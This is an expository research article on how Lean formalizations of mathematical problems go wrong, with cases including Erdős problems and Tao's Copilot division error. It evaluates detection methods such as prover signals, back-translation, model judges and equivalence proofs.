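In January 2026, a faulty statement led to an easy proof. Terence Tao was working with others on a Lean formalization of results around the prime number theorem, which describes how often primes occur. The project needed an inequality for a part about least common multiples, and AlphaProof proved it very quickly. Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated the inequality from the informal text and in several places used division of natural numbers instead of real numbers. Lean therefore rounded 3/2 down to 1, turning n^(3/2) into n. For n = 10,000,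 this changes the value from a million to ten thousand.

Tao thought the mistake was probably his, because he had not reviewed the translation carefully enough. Lean had accepted the statement as well-formed, and it "looked" right. After someone pointed out the error, he approved a repair that also removed the proof, and opened a new task for the intended inequality.

A person proving an estimate with n^(3/2) would probably have wondered why the exponent never mattered. Tao warns that automated tools, unlike human formalizers, may not notice that a lemma is "suspiciously easy to prove". He still considers the tools a net benefit and calls the episode a minor speedbump. If the final theorems were stated correctly, someone would eventually have found the error when trying to use the inequality elsewhere in the project. But this safeguard doesn't cover the final theorems themselves, because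 nothing later in the project depends on them, or open problems, which usually stand alone in their files.

### Three versions of Erdős Problem 124

In 2025, Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's prover Aristotle to prove the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 in *Formal Conjectures*. The problem starts with whole numbers d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

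The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question on the Erdős Problems website was whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. It allowed the power d⁰ = 1, so the sum could include a separate 1 from each base.

With those 1s, the answer is yes, and the proof is short. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, with repetitions. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. If every number in the list is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it, then sums from the list reach every whole number without a gap. To check this condition for a number N in the list, let dᵉ be the first power of a base d that is at least N. The smaller powers of d add up to

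1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (N − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding these bounds over all the bases gives at least N − 1, by the assumption on the bases.

Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li had conjectured something harder in 1996. In their version, the powers start at dᵏ for some k ≥ 1, which excludes 1, and the bases must have no common factor, because such a factor would divide every sum. The short proof does not carry over. If the powers start at d¹, each base contributes 1 less than before, and the total can fall short of N − 1 by as much as r, the number of bases. For 3, 4 and 7, the sums then miss 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the short argument cannot show that the gaps eventually stop.

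| Version | Is 1 allowed as a power? | Other conditions | Does the short proof settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 conjecture | No | No common factor | No |
| Question on the website | Yes | None | Yes |
| Lean statement | Yes | An unintended extra hypothesis | Yes |

*Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean version also had a fault, an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. Deleting the hypothesis therefore left a proof of the question as stated on the website.

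The difference between the website's question and the 1996 conjecture matters more, and comparing the Lean statement with the website would not reveal it. Erdős later asked the question without the condition on common factors. He may have meant to allow 1, which makes the condition unnecessary, or he may have forgotten it. So Aristotle answered a question that Erdős may well have asked, but "AI proves Erdős Problem 124" suggests that it proved the 1996 conjecture, which it did not.

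### What "density" means in Problem 741

The answer to the first part of Erdős Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. For a set A of natural numbers, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can we always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

The density of a set depends on the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to it, as N grows. That share need not settle down to a limit, so there are three common definitions:

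| Reading | When a set has positive density | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural density | The share tends to a positive limit | No |
| Upper density | The share is above some fixed positive level for infinitely many N | Yes |
| Lower density | The share is above some fixed positive level for all large N | Open |

AlphaProof Nexus first disproved the natural-density version. Under that definition, a split can fail just because one part's share keeps rising and falling, even if it never comes near 0. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then pointed out that Erdős had probably meant upper density. They amended the statement, and the agent proved it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the lower-density version is still open.

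The positive answer comes from cutting the number line into blocks, each far longer than everything before it, and putting the members of A in alternate blocks into A₁ and the rest into A₂. At the end of an A₁ block, almost all members of A up to that point belong to A₁, so A₁ + A₁ contains a large share of the integers in that range. The same holds for A₂ at the end of its blocks. This is enough because upper density only requires a large share infinitely often.

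For lower density, the same construction does the opposite of what is needed. At the end of a long A₂ block, every member of A₁ so far comes from before the block, so the sums of two of them cover only a tiny part of the range. A reviewer who asked which step was essential would see that the proof depends on reading "density" as upper density.

Problem 125 had a similar ambiguity. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Does A + B have positive density? The agent first answered the question for natural density. After Tsoukalas and colleagues changed "density" to "lower density", the agent proved that A + B has lower density 0.

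This time, the amended result implies the earlier one, because a set with positive natural density also has positive lower density. It still does not fully describe how dense A + B is, because the upper density could be positive.

### Running provers to find faulty statements

*Formal Conjectures* routinely uses provers in this way. Its maintainers run AlphaProof on new submissions before adding them to the collection. Provers also regularly try to prove and disprove statements already in it, and people inspect any proof or disproof of an open conjecture. These inspections mostly reveal misformalizations, including the one that allowed the trivial solution for induced subgraphs in Problem 918. Researchers compare provers on frozen copies of the collection, in which the maintainers leave errors uncorrected until the next version.

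A proof can also be easy because the solver's answer only restates the question, even when the formal statement is correct. Some problems ask for a value, such as the smallest n with a certain property, and the solver must supply both the value and a proof. A solver could give "the smallest n with this property" as the value, and would then only have to prove that some such n exists. *Formal Conjectures* notes that Lean can check whether an answer leads to a valid proof, but not whether the answer is mathematically meaningful.

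Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the strongest version of AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems that were in the collection in early February 2026. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%, and after each success experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. Problems 125 and 741(i) are among the nine, but only in their amended forms, so at least two of the nine successes came after an earlier success on an unintended reading. The paper describes the agent as a useful detector of misformalizations and mentions "several" of them, but its account of the run does not give the number of accepted proofs that the experts rejected.

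Adamczewski and Bloom count the nine resolved statements as seven problems, of which they consider four unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. Whether Problem 741 is resolved depends on how "density" is read. The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12, and for Problem 138 it proved only the variant about differences.

The same paper reports results for 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Gemini had translated into Lean. The agent had to prove that each Lean definition gave the first few terms of its sequence before it could attempt the conjecture, and it resolved 44 of the 492. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses the same statements to compare language models, says the human review of the 44 results found no misformalizations. But Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the 44 as proofs of conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly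 formalized and previously unproven, so they may have excluded faulty ones before counting. If so, the absence of errors among the 44 doesn't show how often an accepted proof came from a faulty statement. *OEIS Open* says it is likely that at least some of the 492 are misformalized and that these are easier to resolve.

A proof sometimes reveals a misunderstanding because it gives someone a reason to ask the author. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list is about whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample for the complex case, and the agent proved that the counterexample is correct.

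### How strong the signal is

How suspicious a proof should make a reviewer depends on how often the prover succeeds on faithful statements. Suppose that a share f of the statements in a collection are easy by mistake, that a prover solves a share s of those, and that it solves a share g of the rest. The probability that a solved statement is one of the faulty ones is then

f·s / (f·s + (1 − f)·g).

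As an illustration, take 1,000 statements of open problems, of which 100 are easy by mistake. Suppose the prover solves 80% of these but only 2% of the other 900. It solves 80 faulty statements and 18 genuine ones, so 80 of its 98 successes, or 82%, are false. If a better prover solves 30% of the genuine ones, it solves 270 of them, and the faulty share falls to 80 out of 350, or 23%. The table repeats the calculation for other values, always with s = 80%:

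| Easy by mistake (f) | Genuine ones solved (g) | Successes per 1,000 | Faulty successes | Probability that a success is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 98 | 80 | 82% |
| 10% | 30% | 350 | 80 | 23% |
| 10% | 80% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 3% | 2% | 43 | 24 | 55% |
| 3% | 30% | 315 | 24 | 8% |

In the third row, the prover solves genuine and faulty statements equally often, so a statement it proves is as likely to be faulty as one picked at random. The first three rows each contain 80 faulty successes. As provers improve, each success is less likely to be faulty, but reviewers have to inspect more successes to find the same 80 errors.

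The low g is realistic for open problems. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 2.5% of the Erdős statements, counting the two in their amended forms. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%. A sudden success on one of those problems would still be a good reason to reread the statement, but a weaker one than elsewhere, because Bloom chose or reviewed the Lean statements.

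A machine proof of a known theorem is hardly evidence of a fault in the formal statement, because one would expect a proof. *Formal Conjectures* includes a test set of 100 statements that are not open problems. Half are solved research problems, and the rest are textbook results and simple checks. With access to Lean, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 each proved between 59% and 68% of the set.

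Reviewers can get a clearer warning of a misformalized statement by running a weak prover as well as a strong one. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave AlphaProof alone about 64 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips for each of the nine problems that their agent had resolved, and it solved none. Versions of the simpler agent with smaller Gemini models also solved none. If one of these weaker systems proved an open Erdős problem, that would be stronger evidence of a misformalization than a proof by the full agent. A fast or inexpensive proof is also a warning sign, but a less reliable one. The agents' proofs of the second part of Problem 741 cost less than $25 each on average, and that result passed the experts' check.

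### Wrong statements that are still hard

In the first row of the table, the prover fails on 902 statements, of which only 20 are easy by mistake. A failure therefore lowers the probability of that kind of error from 10% to about 2%. But it doesn't show whether a statement is wrong in a way that leaves it hard to prove.

Such errors are common. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of the same 100 statements after their release, which found at least 14 unfaithful ones:

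- 7 had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard as intended
- 4 could not be proved as written
- 3 were weaker than intended, and at most 2 of these had a trivial shortcut

An unexpectedly easy proof could have exposed at most 3 of the 14. If the 4 unprovable statements are false, a disproof would have exposed them too. But AlphaProof attempted the whole set ten times at each of two search budgets and did not disprove anything.

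A small mistake can replace one hard problem with another. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If a formalizer types p + 4 by mistake, the Lean statement is a different open problem. No prover has solved either problem, so even years of failed attempts wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone has to compare the Lean statement with the source to find it.

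## Comparing the statement with its source by back-translation and model judges

Few people know both Lean and the relevant mathematics well enough to compare a formal statement with its source, and large collections contain thousands of statements. Language models can help by translating the Lean into English for a person to compare with the source, or by directly judging whether the formal statement and the source match.

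### Translating the Lean back into English

*Back-translation* turns a formal statement back into ordinary language, so that a mathematician who knows no Lean can compare it with the source. The English has to come from the Lean alone, and most of the procedure serves that purpose:

1. Collect the formal statement, the `variable` lines that affect it, and every definition that is not in Mathlib. Have Lean display types and brackets.
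2. Remove the source, the comments and the theorem's name. Give new definitions neutral names such as `P` and `Q`.
3. Start a fresh session with a model that did not write the Lean. Ask for a literal version, with one sentence for each variable, hypothesis and conclusion, and with the values at 0 and in other edge cases.
4. Give the English and the source to a person, or to a second model that has not received the Lean, and ask for a list of every difference.
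5. Look up each difference in the Lean, since the translator may have made the mistake.

Step 2 is easy to skip. Lean files often quote the informal statement in a comment above the theorem, and a model that receives the comment can return a perfect English translation without using the Lean code.

Even with a clean input, the translator may correct an error without reporting it. The FormalMath problem about divisor sums is vacuous because its hypothesis includes n = 0. Such textbook problems nearly always concern positive integers, so a model may well write "for every positive integer n" where the Lean statement covers every natural number. The English then matches the source, and the vacuous statement passes the check.

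The translator may also misread the statement in the same way as the formalizer. In the prime number theorem project, GitHub Copilot wrote an exponent 3/2 that Lean rounds down to 1. A translator that reads 3/2 as an ordinary fraction returns n^(3/2), as in the source, so the comparison misses the error. Using a different model may not help, because this misreading is a natural one. It is safer to ask the translator for a few values and compare them with Lean's. For n = 4, the translator's n^(3/2) is 8, but `#eval (4 : ℕ) ^ (3 / 2)` gives 4.

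A third kind of failure comes from names. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, show a definition that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both produced for a problem in algebraic geometry. The problem concerns morphisms, which are maps between the spaces that the subject studies. Roughly, a morphism to S is projective if its domain fits as a closed subspace into a projective space over S. Being proper is a weaker condition, similar to compactness. Every projective morphism is proper, but some proper morphisms are not projective. The models wrote:

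```lean
class IsProjective {S X : Scheme} (f : X ⟶ S) : Prop where
  isProper : IsProper f

theorem projective_isProper {S X : Scheme} (f : X ⟶ S) [IsProjective f] :
    IsProper f :=
  IsProjective.isProper
```

The first two lines define "projective" to mean "proper", so the theorem means only that proper morphisms are proper. If the source claim is that every projective morphism is proper, and a translator receives the theorem without the definition, the obvious translation is "Every projective morphism of schemes is proper." This matches the source and is a true textbook theorem, so the wrong formal statement passes the check.

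A literal translation that included the definition and replaced the names would be "A morphism has property P if it is proper. Every morphism with property P is proper." This is obviously trivial. The proof is another warning sign, since it only extracts the conclusion from the definition.

### Asking for a verdict

Lean Workbook (2024), a collection of about 140,000 machine-translated problems, used back-translation as a filter, with a model comparing each back-translation to the original English. Peng, Yao and colleagues later inspected 50 of its entries by a strict standard and found 84% correct (*CriticLean*, 2025). FormalAlign (2024) scored how well a formal statement matched its source. Newer systems usually give both texts to a general-purpose model and ask whether they agree.

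The simplest method is to ask the model for one verdict on the whole statement. This is quick, but the model can miss one wrong clause among nine correct ones. A checklist makes the model judge the variables, hypotheses, quantifiers and conclusion separately.

An AI agent's version of Brahmagupta's formula, written for Han and colleagues' benchmark, shows the benefit. The formula gives the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie on a circle. The agent's Lean theorem has the right formula in its conclusion, but K, which should be the area, is just a number. A hypothesis named `harea` sets K equal to the sum of two expressions for the areas of triangles, and no term in the statement is defined as the quadrilateral's area. A judge that has to find the Lean counterpart of "K is the area" is more likely to notice this than one that looks for the formula.

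Checklists can also cause more false alarms. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly objecting to each correct clause, it will reject a correct statement with ten clauses about 18% of the time. A checklist made from the source also omits any convention that the source leaves out.

Another approach is to train a *critic*, a model specialized in these verdicts. Peng and colleagues used 4,000 pairs of informal and Lean statements that experts had labelled, half of them correct. During training, the critic received a reward whenever its verdict matched the expert's. They tested it and other models on CriticLeanBench, a separate set of 250 correct and 250 incorrect pairs:

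| Judge | Incorrect pairs accepted | Correct pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 150 (60.0%) | 11 (4.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 (17.2%) | 11 (4.4%) |
| Qwen3-32B, before critic training | 62 (24.8%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Qwen3-32B, after critic training | 36 (14.4%) | 29 (11.6%) |

After training, Qwen3-32B accepted 26 fewer incorrect pairs but rejected 19 more correct ones, so it became stricter more than it became better at telling them apart. For Qwen2.5-32B, similar training cut false acceptances from 45.6% to 16.4% but raised false rejections from 8.4% to 39.6%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. A stricter judge is useful to a team that has enough statements to discard some good ones, but less so to a reviewer who has to investigate every rejection.

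These false-acceptance rates also probably understate how often the judges accept incorrect statements that compile. Fifty of the incorrect pairs did not compile, and the benchmark includes the compiler's error messages, so a judge should reject those easily. If Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all 50, its 43 false acceptances came from the other 200, a rate of 21.5%.

### Judges compared with experts

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents ConsistencyCheck, a test set of 859 expert-labelled pairs. Its human-written Lean statements come from miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems, and from ProofNet. The experts found semantic errors in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements. The higher figure is plausible because Han and colleagues left 31% of ProofNet out of their own tests due to known faults in its reference statements, although the exact share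 depends on the version and the standard used.

The best judge classified 85.8% of the ConsistencyCheck items correctly, but a high score is easier to reach because most of the items are faithful. The set has 859 items, which is also the total of miniF2F's 488 problems and ProofNet's 371. If it contains each problem once, about 223 of the statements are wrong, and a judge that accepted everything would be right 74% of the time.

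Chen and colleagues consider the judges reliable enough to compare translation systems, since their system, ReForm, beat the strongest alternatives by 22.6 percentage points on average. A difference that large is unlikely to be random noise. But during training, ReForm received its main reward when a critic from the CriticLean project accepted its translation. Some of the improvement could therefore come from unfaithful statements that the judges accept.

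Han and colleagues tested judges on harder material. ShadowBench has 178 problems at postgraduate to research level, and AI systems have to write the definitions, the formal statement and the proof. Two experts assessed the outputs that compiled from six configurations of coding agents. The published rates correspond to 242 outputs, of which only 43 were faithful. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, with three votes each, and the majority of the nine votes decided. The same panel also judged ProofNet translations by Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The counts below come from the published rates:

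| Test | Unfaithful statements accepted | Faithful statements rejected | Agreement with experts | Agreement if every verdict were the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 10 of 18 (56%) | 8 of 72 (11%) | 80.0% | 80.0% (accept all) |
| ShadowBench | 13 of 199 (7%) | 39 of 43 (91%) | 78.5% | 82.2% (reject all) |

The panel was too lenient on the short undergraduate statements and too strict on the long advanced ones. In both tests, giving the same verdict on every statement would have matched the experts at least as often. On ShadowBench, the panel accepted only 17 statements, and 13 of those were wrong.

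Unlike in ordinary reviewing, the judges were also told to reject a statement if its proof was unsound or relied on a faulty auxiliary result, while the experts assessed whether the theorem matched the source. Some of the 39 false rejections may therefore be due to the proofs. The false acceptances are harder to explain, because the judges also had a correct Lean statement for comparison. The paper's own metric, which relies on implications that Lean can check, agreed with the experts on 98.8% of the outputs, but it needs a correct reference statement for each problem, which someone must first prepare and review.

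The panel was not good at ranking systems either. Its ranking of the six configurations had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the experts' ranking, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Ranking the configurations by how many of their outputs compiled gave 0.99. The comparison is coarse because it covers only six configurations, but it does not support using judges to rank systems on material this hard.

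### Finding the phrase that is wrong

A verdict of "unfaithful" is more useful if it identifies the fault. In FaithAlign, the test set introduced in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, judges must link each phrase of the source to the matching part of the Lean code and label each link. They also label any phrase without a counterpart to show whether the omission matters. A statement counts as unfaithful if any of its links is unfaithful.

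One of its examples is an exercise from Serge Lang's *Algebra*, to show that Nⁿ = 0 if N is a strictly upper triangular n × n matrix. A simplified alignment looks like this:

| Source | Lean | Label |
|---|---|---|
| N is an n × n matrix | `Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n)` | Faithful |
| The entries lie in any commutative ring (a convention stated 43 pages before the exercise) | `ℝ` | Unfaithful |
| The entry in row i and column j is 0 if i ≥ j | `∀ i j, i ≥ j → N i j = 0` | Faithful |
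| Nⁿ = 0 | `N ^ n = 0` | Faithful |

The fault is easy to see once the table includes the convention. Someone who compares only the exercise with the Lean statement has no reason to object to real numbers.

Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating the 460 items, of which 296 are unfaithful. Given the relevant context, GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, reached 93.1% accuracy on whole-item verdicts, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A model can miss defects and still give the right verdict, because correctly identifying one is enough to show that an item is unfaithful.

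Some of the misses are due to strict scoring of which phrases belong together. Under a looser rule that lets one reported link cover several annotated ones, the figures rise to 39.2% and 9.8%. Most missed defects were in phrases that the models never linked to anything, so they never judged them. For Astra, this was true of 68.6% of the defects in links involving context.

Astra found exactly one defect in 68% of the items that had two. Fixing only the reported defect would therefore often leave an error in place. Both the judge and the human reviewer need to check the repaired statement again, the judge preferably without seeing its earlier answer.

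A companion set tests whether models detect missing information. Astra did so for only 28.2% of 85 items whose faithfulness depends on missing context. One item is Euclid's theorem about the base angles of an isosceles triangle. Its Lean statement assumes only that two sides are equal, which is faithful if equilateral triangles count as isosceles, but Euclid's definition excludes them. Astra gave the right verdict in all three attempts when the instructions specified either convention, but answered "faithful" each time when they specified neither.

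The researchers also prepared two versions of each of the 85 items, one with context that makes the Lean faithful and one with context that makes it unfaithful. Astra wrongly rejected 3.1% of the faithful versions and accepted none of the unfaithful ones. These low error rates apply when someone has already identified the ambiguity and supplied the context that resolves it, which is often the hard part of a review.

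### When judges make the same mistakes

A common way to reduce false acceptances is to accept a statement only if two judges agree that it is faithful. Suppose each judge accepts 17.2% of the unfaithful statements and rejects 4.4% of the faithful ones, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on CriticLeanBench. If their errors were independent, the pair would accept 3.0% of the unfaithful statements but reject 8.6% of the faithful ones. If they always made the same errors, adding the second judge would leave both rates unchanged.

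*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) reports that requiring QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B to agree detected subtle differences better than using either model alone. Its test set has 800 problems, each with a correct Lean statement and similar incorrect ones. Both models come from the Qwen family, though, so they probably miss some of the same errors.

Asking the same model again helps much less, because a model that misses an item once usually keeps missing it. If Astra's three attempts at each unfaithful FaithAlign item were independent, with a 34.3% chance of finding all the defects each time, at least one attempt would succeed for 72% of the items. The actual figure is 37.8%. On average across all eight models, a model missed 64.0% of the defects in all three attempts.

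Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, as the ShadowBench panel did. They were probably trained on many of the same texts, they receive the same misleading names, and they compare the Lean with the same source. If the source is wrong, they may all accept a Lean statement that faithfully copies the error, as happened with the claim about holomorphic functions in Beyond Compilation.

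Giving the judges different inputs is more useful than giving them all the same one. One judge can get the source chapter, and another only a back-translation with neutral names. Testing the definitions and trying to disprove the statement add even more, because their results don't depend on whether the text looks right.

### Where verdicts fit into a review

Han and colleagues paid about $480 for 27,621 verdicts from model judges on 3,069 candidate statements, or about 16 cents for the nine verdicts on each statement. At that price, a reviewer can run judges on a whole collection before reading any of it and begin with the statements that received the most objections. An expert may need only a minute to confirm or dismiss an objection that names a specific phrase. Asking the judges to list missing conventions is also worthwhile, although the results for isosceles triangles and similar cases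 show that the list will be incomplete.

A reviewer should first run the judges on a sample of statements from the same field that are already known to be right or wrong. On material like ShadowBench, the panel would reject 225 of 242 statements, so its verdicts would be of little use for ordering the queue. A reviewer can move an accepted statement further down the queue, but none of these tests supports relying on a statement that only models have checked.

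Judges are also useful for producing training data, where some errors are tolerable. Peng and colleagues had a small model translate 50 competition problems. Human reviewers found 38% of the translations correct after one attempt, 54% when the model retried until the Lean code compiled, and 84% when it retried until a critic also accepted the result. Eight of the 50 translations the critic accepted were still wrong.

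Retrying gives a judge more chances to accept an incorrect statement. Suppose the translator cannot formalize a problem correctly and the judge accepts 14.4% of incorrect statements. If ten attempts were independent, the judge would have a 79% chance of accepting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, because the translator repeats its errors and the judge repeats its verdicts. In a larger run with 500 problems, the critic accepted a translation for 12.6% of them on the first attempt and for 52.8% within 200 attempts, and it never accepted one for the rest.

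Peng and colleagues used this process to build FineLeanCorpus, a collection of 285,957 statements that they describe as fully verified. In human checks of samples, accuracy ranged from 69% to 100% depending on the source of the problems, and was 73% for the source that supplies 70% of the collection. Weighted by the size of each source, accuracy averages 77%, which would mean about 65,000 unfaithful statements. The samples may predate a final filter that Peng and colleagues expected to remove 74.7% of the remaining errors. If so, and if the filter removed no correct statements, about 20,000 of the 285,957 statements would be unfaithful.

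## Comparing formalizations by proving them equivalent

Lean can relate two formal statements to each other, but it cannot compare a formal statement with an English one. *Equivalence proving* tests a new formal version of a theorem, the *candidate*, against one that people have already reviewed, the *reference*, by deriving each from the other. Lean checks both derivations, so no model has to judge whether the two versions are equivalent.

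Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, give a small pair that passes, lightly rewritten here:

```lean
variable {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
-- reference
theorem sQ (hG : Even (Fintype.card G)) : ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹
-- candidate
theorem sP (h : Fintype.card G % 2 = 0) : ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹
```

Both say that a finite group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. They differ only in how they express "even". To derive the candidate, one assumes the reference, converts the hypothesis and applies the reference to it:

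```lean
have hG : Even (Fintype.card G) := Nat.even_iff.mpr h
exact sQ hG
```

The other direction uses the same library fact backwards. Neither derivation proves anything about groups.

### Why plain equivalence accepts too much

Lean also accepts this:

```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

The underscores show that the proof of each direction reaches its conclusion without using the hypothesis. Any two statements provable in Lean can therefore be proved equivalent, and so can any two that are refutable in Lean. Of the five faulty versions of the theorem about largest elements, this test would reject only the false one.

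Better provers find more of these shortcuts. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) took 104 pairs of statements that they had judged non-equivalent and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to derive each statement from the other. With no restrictions on how it wrote the proofs, the model succeeded in both directions for 45 pairs.

For an open problem, two formalizations can't be shown equivalent by simply proving both. Nobody knows how to derive the twin prime conjecture from the version with p + 4 instead of p + 2, so requiring a proof of equivalence would expose that typo. But two open statements can also be equivalent for deep reasons. In 1984, Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about sums of divisors. That inequality would be a poor translation of a statement about the zeros of the zeta function, even if the equivalence were proved in Lean.

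The shortcuts are harmless to a reader who only wants the result, because a proof of the candidate, together with any checked derivation of the reference from it, is a proof of the reference. They matter when someone needs to know whether the candidate is a good translation, for example to score a translation system or filter its output.

### Restricting the derivation

Lean has a much stricter test of its own, definitional equality, which holds if two expressions become the same when Lean unfolds definitions and computes. This is too strict because, for a natural number n, it counts n + 0 and n as equal, but not 0 + n and n.

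A useful test has to lie between these extremes. According to Liu and colleagues, LeanEuclid (Murphy and colleagues, 2024) provided an early one. It compared formal statements using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, but it worked only in Euclidean geometry.

Liu and colleagues wanted a test for all of mathematics and called theirs BEq, for Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence. Fix a set of allowed tactics, and write P ← Q if some sequence of them turns Q into a statement that is definitionally equal to P. Then P and Q are equivalent if P ← Q and Q ← P. With no tactics allowed, this is definitional equality, and each added tactic moves it towards plain equivalence. In practice, BEq works like this:

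1. Give Lean one statement as a theorem, with `sorry` for its proof, and the other as the goal.
2. Try `exact?`, which searches the assumptions and the library for something that closes the goal.
3. If that fails, have a language model attempt a proof with eleven tactics: `apply`, `cases'`, `constructor`, `exact`, `exact?`, `ext`, `have`, `intro`, `intros`, `rw` and `use`.
4. Accept the direction only if the proof names the assumed theorem.
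5. Swap the statements and repeat.

The list leaves out stronger automation such as `simp` and `ring`, which can prove many goals from scratch.

BEq+ replaces the language model with fixed strategies, so it gives reproducible results and needs only an ordinary processor. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, introduced it, and their preprint, *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), gives the algorithm. In each direction, BEq+ tries three things in turn:

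- It runs `exact?` and accepts the result if the proof uses the assumed theorem.
- It matches the conclusion of the assumed theorem with the goal, then tries to derive the theorem's hypotheses from those of the goal.
- It derives the theorem's hypotheses first, adds its conclusion as a known fact, and tries to finish from there.

BEq+ uses automatic tactics, including a relative of `simp`, for the remaining steps. These tactics let it accept more rewordings, but they can also prove facts that were supposed to come from the assumed theorem.

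### Agreement with human labels

The table collects tests of both methods against human labels, and tests of a newer search from the SemantEq project. The published percentages for BEq match the counts in its three rows.

| Method | Test set | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | 200 pairs labelled for the BEq paper | 51 of 70 (73%) | 0 of 130 |
| BEq | Machine translations of miniF2F | 57 of 122 (47%) | 1 of 83 |
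| BEq | Machine translations of ProofNet | 8 of 49 (16%) | 0 of 44 |
| BEq+ | Test part of ProofNetVerif | 230 of 471 (49%) | 8 of 832 |
| SemantEq search | Test part of ProofNetVerif | 242 of 471 (51%) | 0 of 832 |

The second and third rows come from *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), which proposes a competing measure. Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 labelled pairs, from machine translations of ProofNet.

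On these sets, an acceptance was nearly always right, but a rejection was weak evidence that two statements differed. Of the 70 equivalent pairs in the BEq paper, `exact?` alone accepted 47, and the language model added only four more. Poiroux and colleagues report that BEq+ did worse on longer statements. It recognized 62.5% of the faithful candidates when the reference had fewer than 115 characters, but only 29.6% when the reference had more than 165.

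BEq+ and human scores ranked 65 combinations of model and method similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.872 (1 would mean identical rankings). However, the BEq+ scores were too low. For the best GPT-4o configuration, people judged 45.1% of the translations correct, while BEq+ accepted 23.4%. BEq+ can therefore show which of two systems translates undergraduate exercises better, but not how often either is right.

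Even the rankings may not hold for harder problems. Han and colleagues report that BEq+ agreed with the experts on 80.6% of the outputs for the advanced problems in ShadowBench, slightly less often than a check that rejected every output would have.

### Derivations that name a statement without needing it

Restricting the tactics does not fully prevent the shortcut. Li and colleagues show a pair that BEq+ accepted, here without the line that introduces the metric space:

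```lean
-- reference
(hA : IsClosed A) (hB : IsClosed B) (hAB : Disjoint A B) : SeparatedNhds A B
-- candidate
(hA : IsClosed A) (hB : IsClosed B) (h : A ∩ B = ∅) : Disjoint A B
```

The reference statement is that any two disjoint closed sets lie in disjoint open sets. The candidate statement is only that closed sets with no common point are disjoint, which is trivial.

To derive the candidate, BEq+ first showed that A and B are disjoint, which is a hypothesis of the reference. It applied the reference to get the open sets, and concluded from them that A and B are disjoint, which it had already shown. To derive the reference, it used a Mathlib theorem that proves the reference outright. The script names the candidate, but the proof term that the kernel checks does not contain it.

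To look for more such failures, Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them. They had picked ten of these because BEq+ was already known to accept them. The other 44 were among 50 pairs constructed so that the library could easily prove the differing part, and they included all 18 pairs in which one statement had an extra true claim. These results show which errors BEq+ misses, but not how often those errors occur in practice.

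SemantEq defines the allowed steps instead of the allowed tactics. The four kinds of step are rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, changing or specializing a variable, and weakening a statement, for instance by dropping part of its conclusion. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other. The pair about even groups needs a single rewrite.

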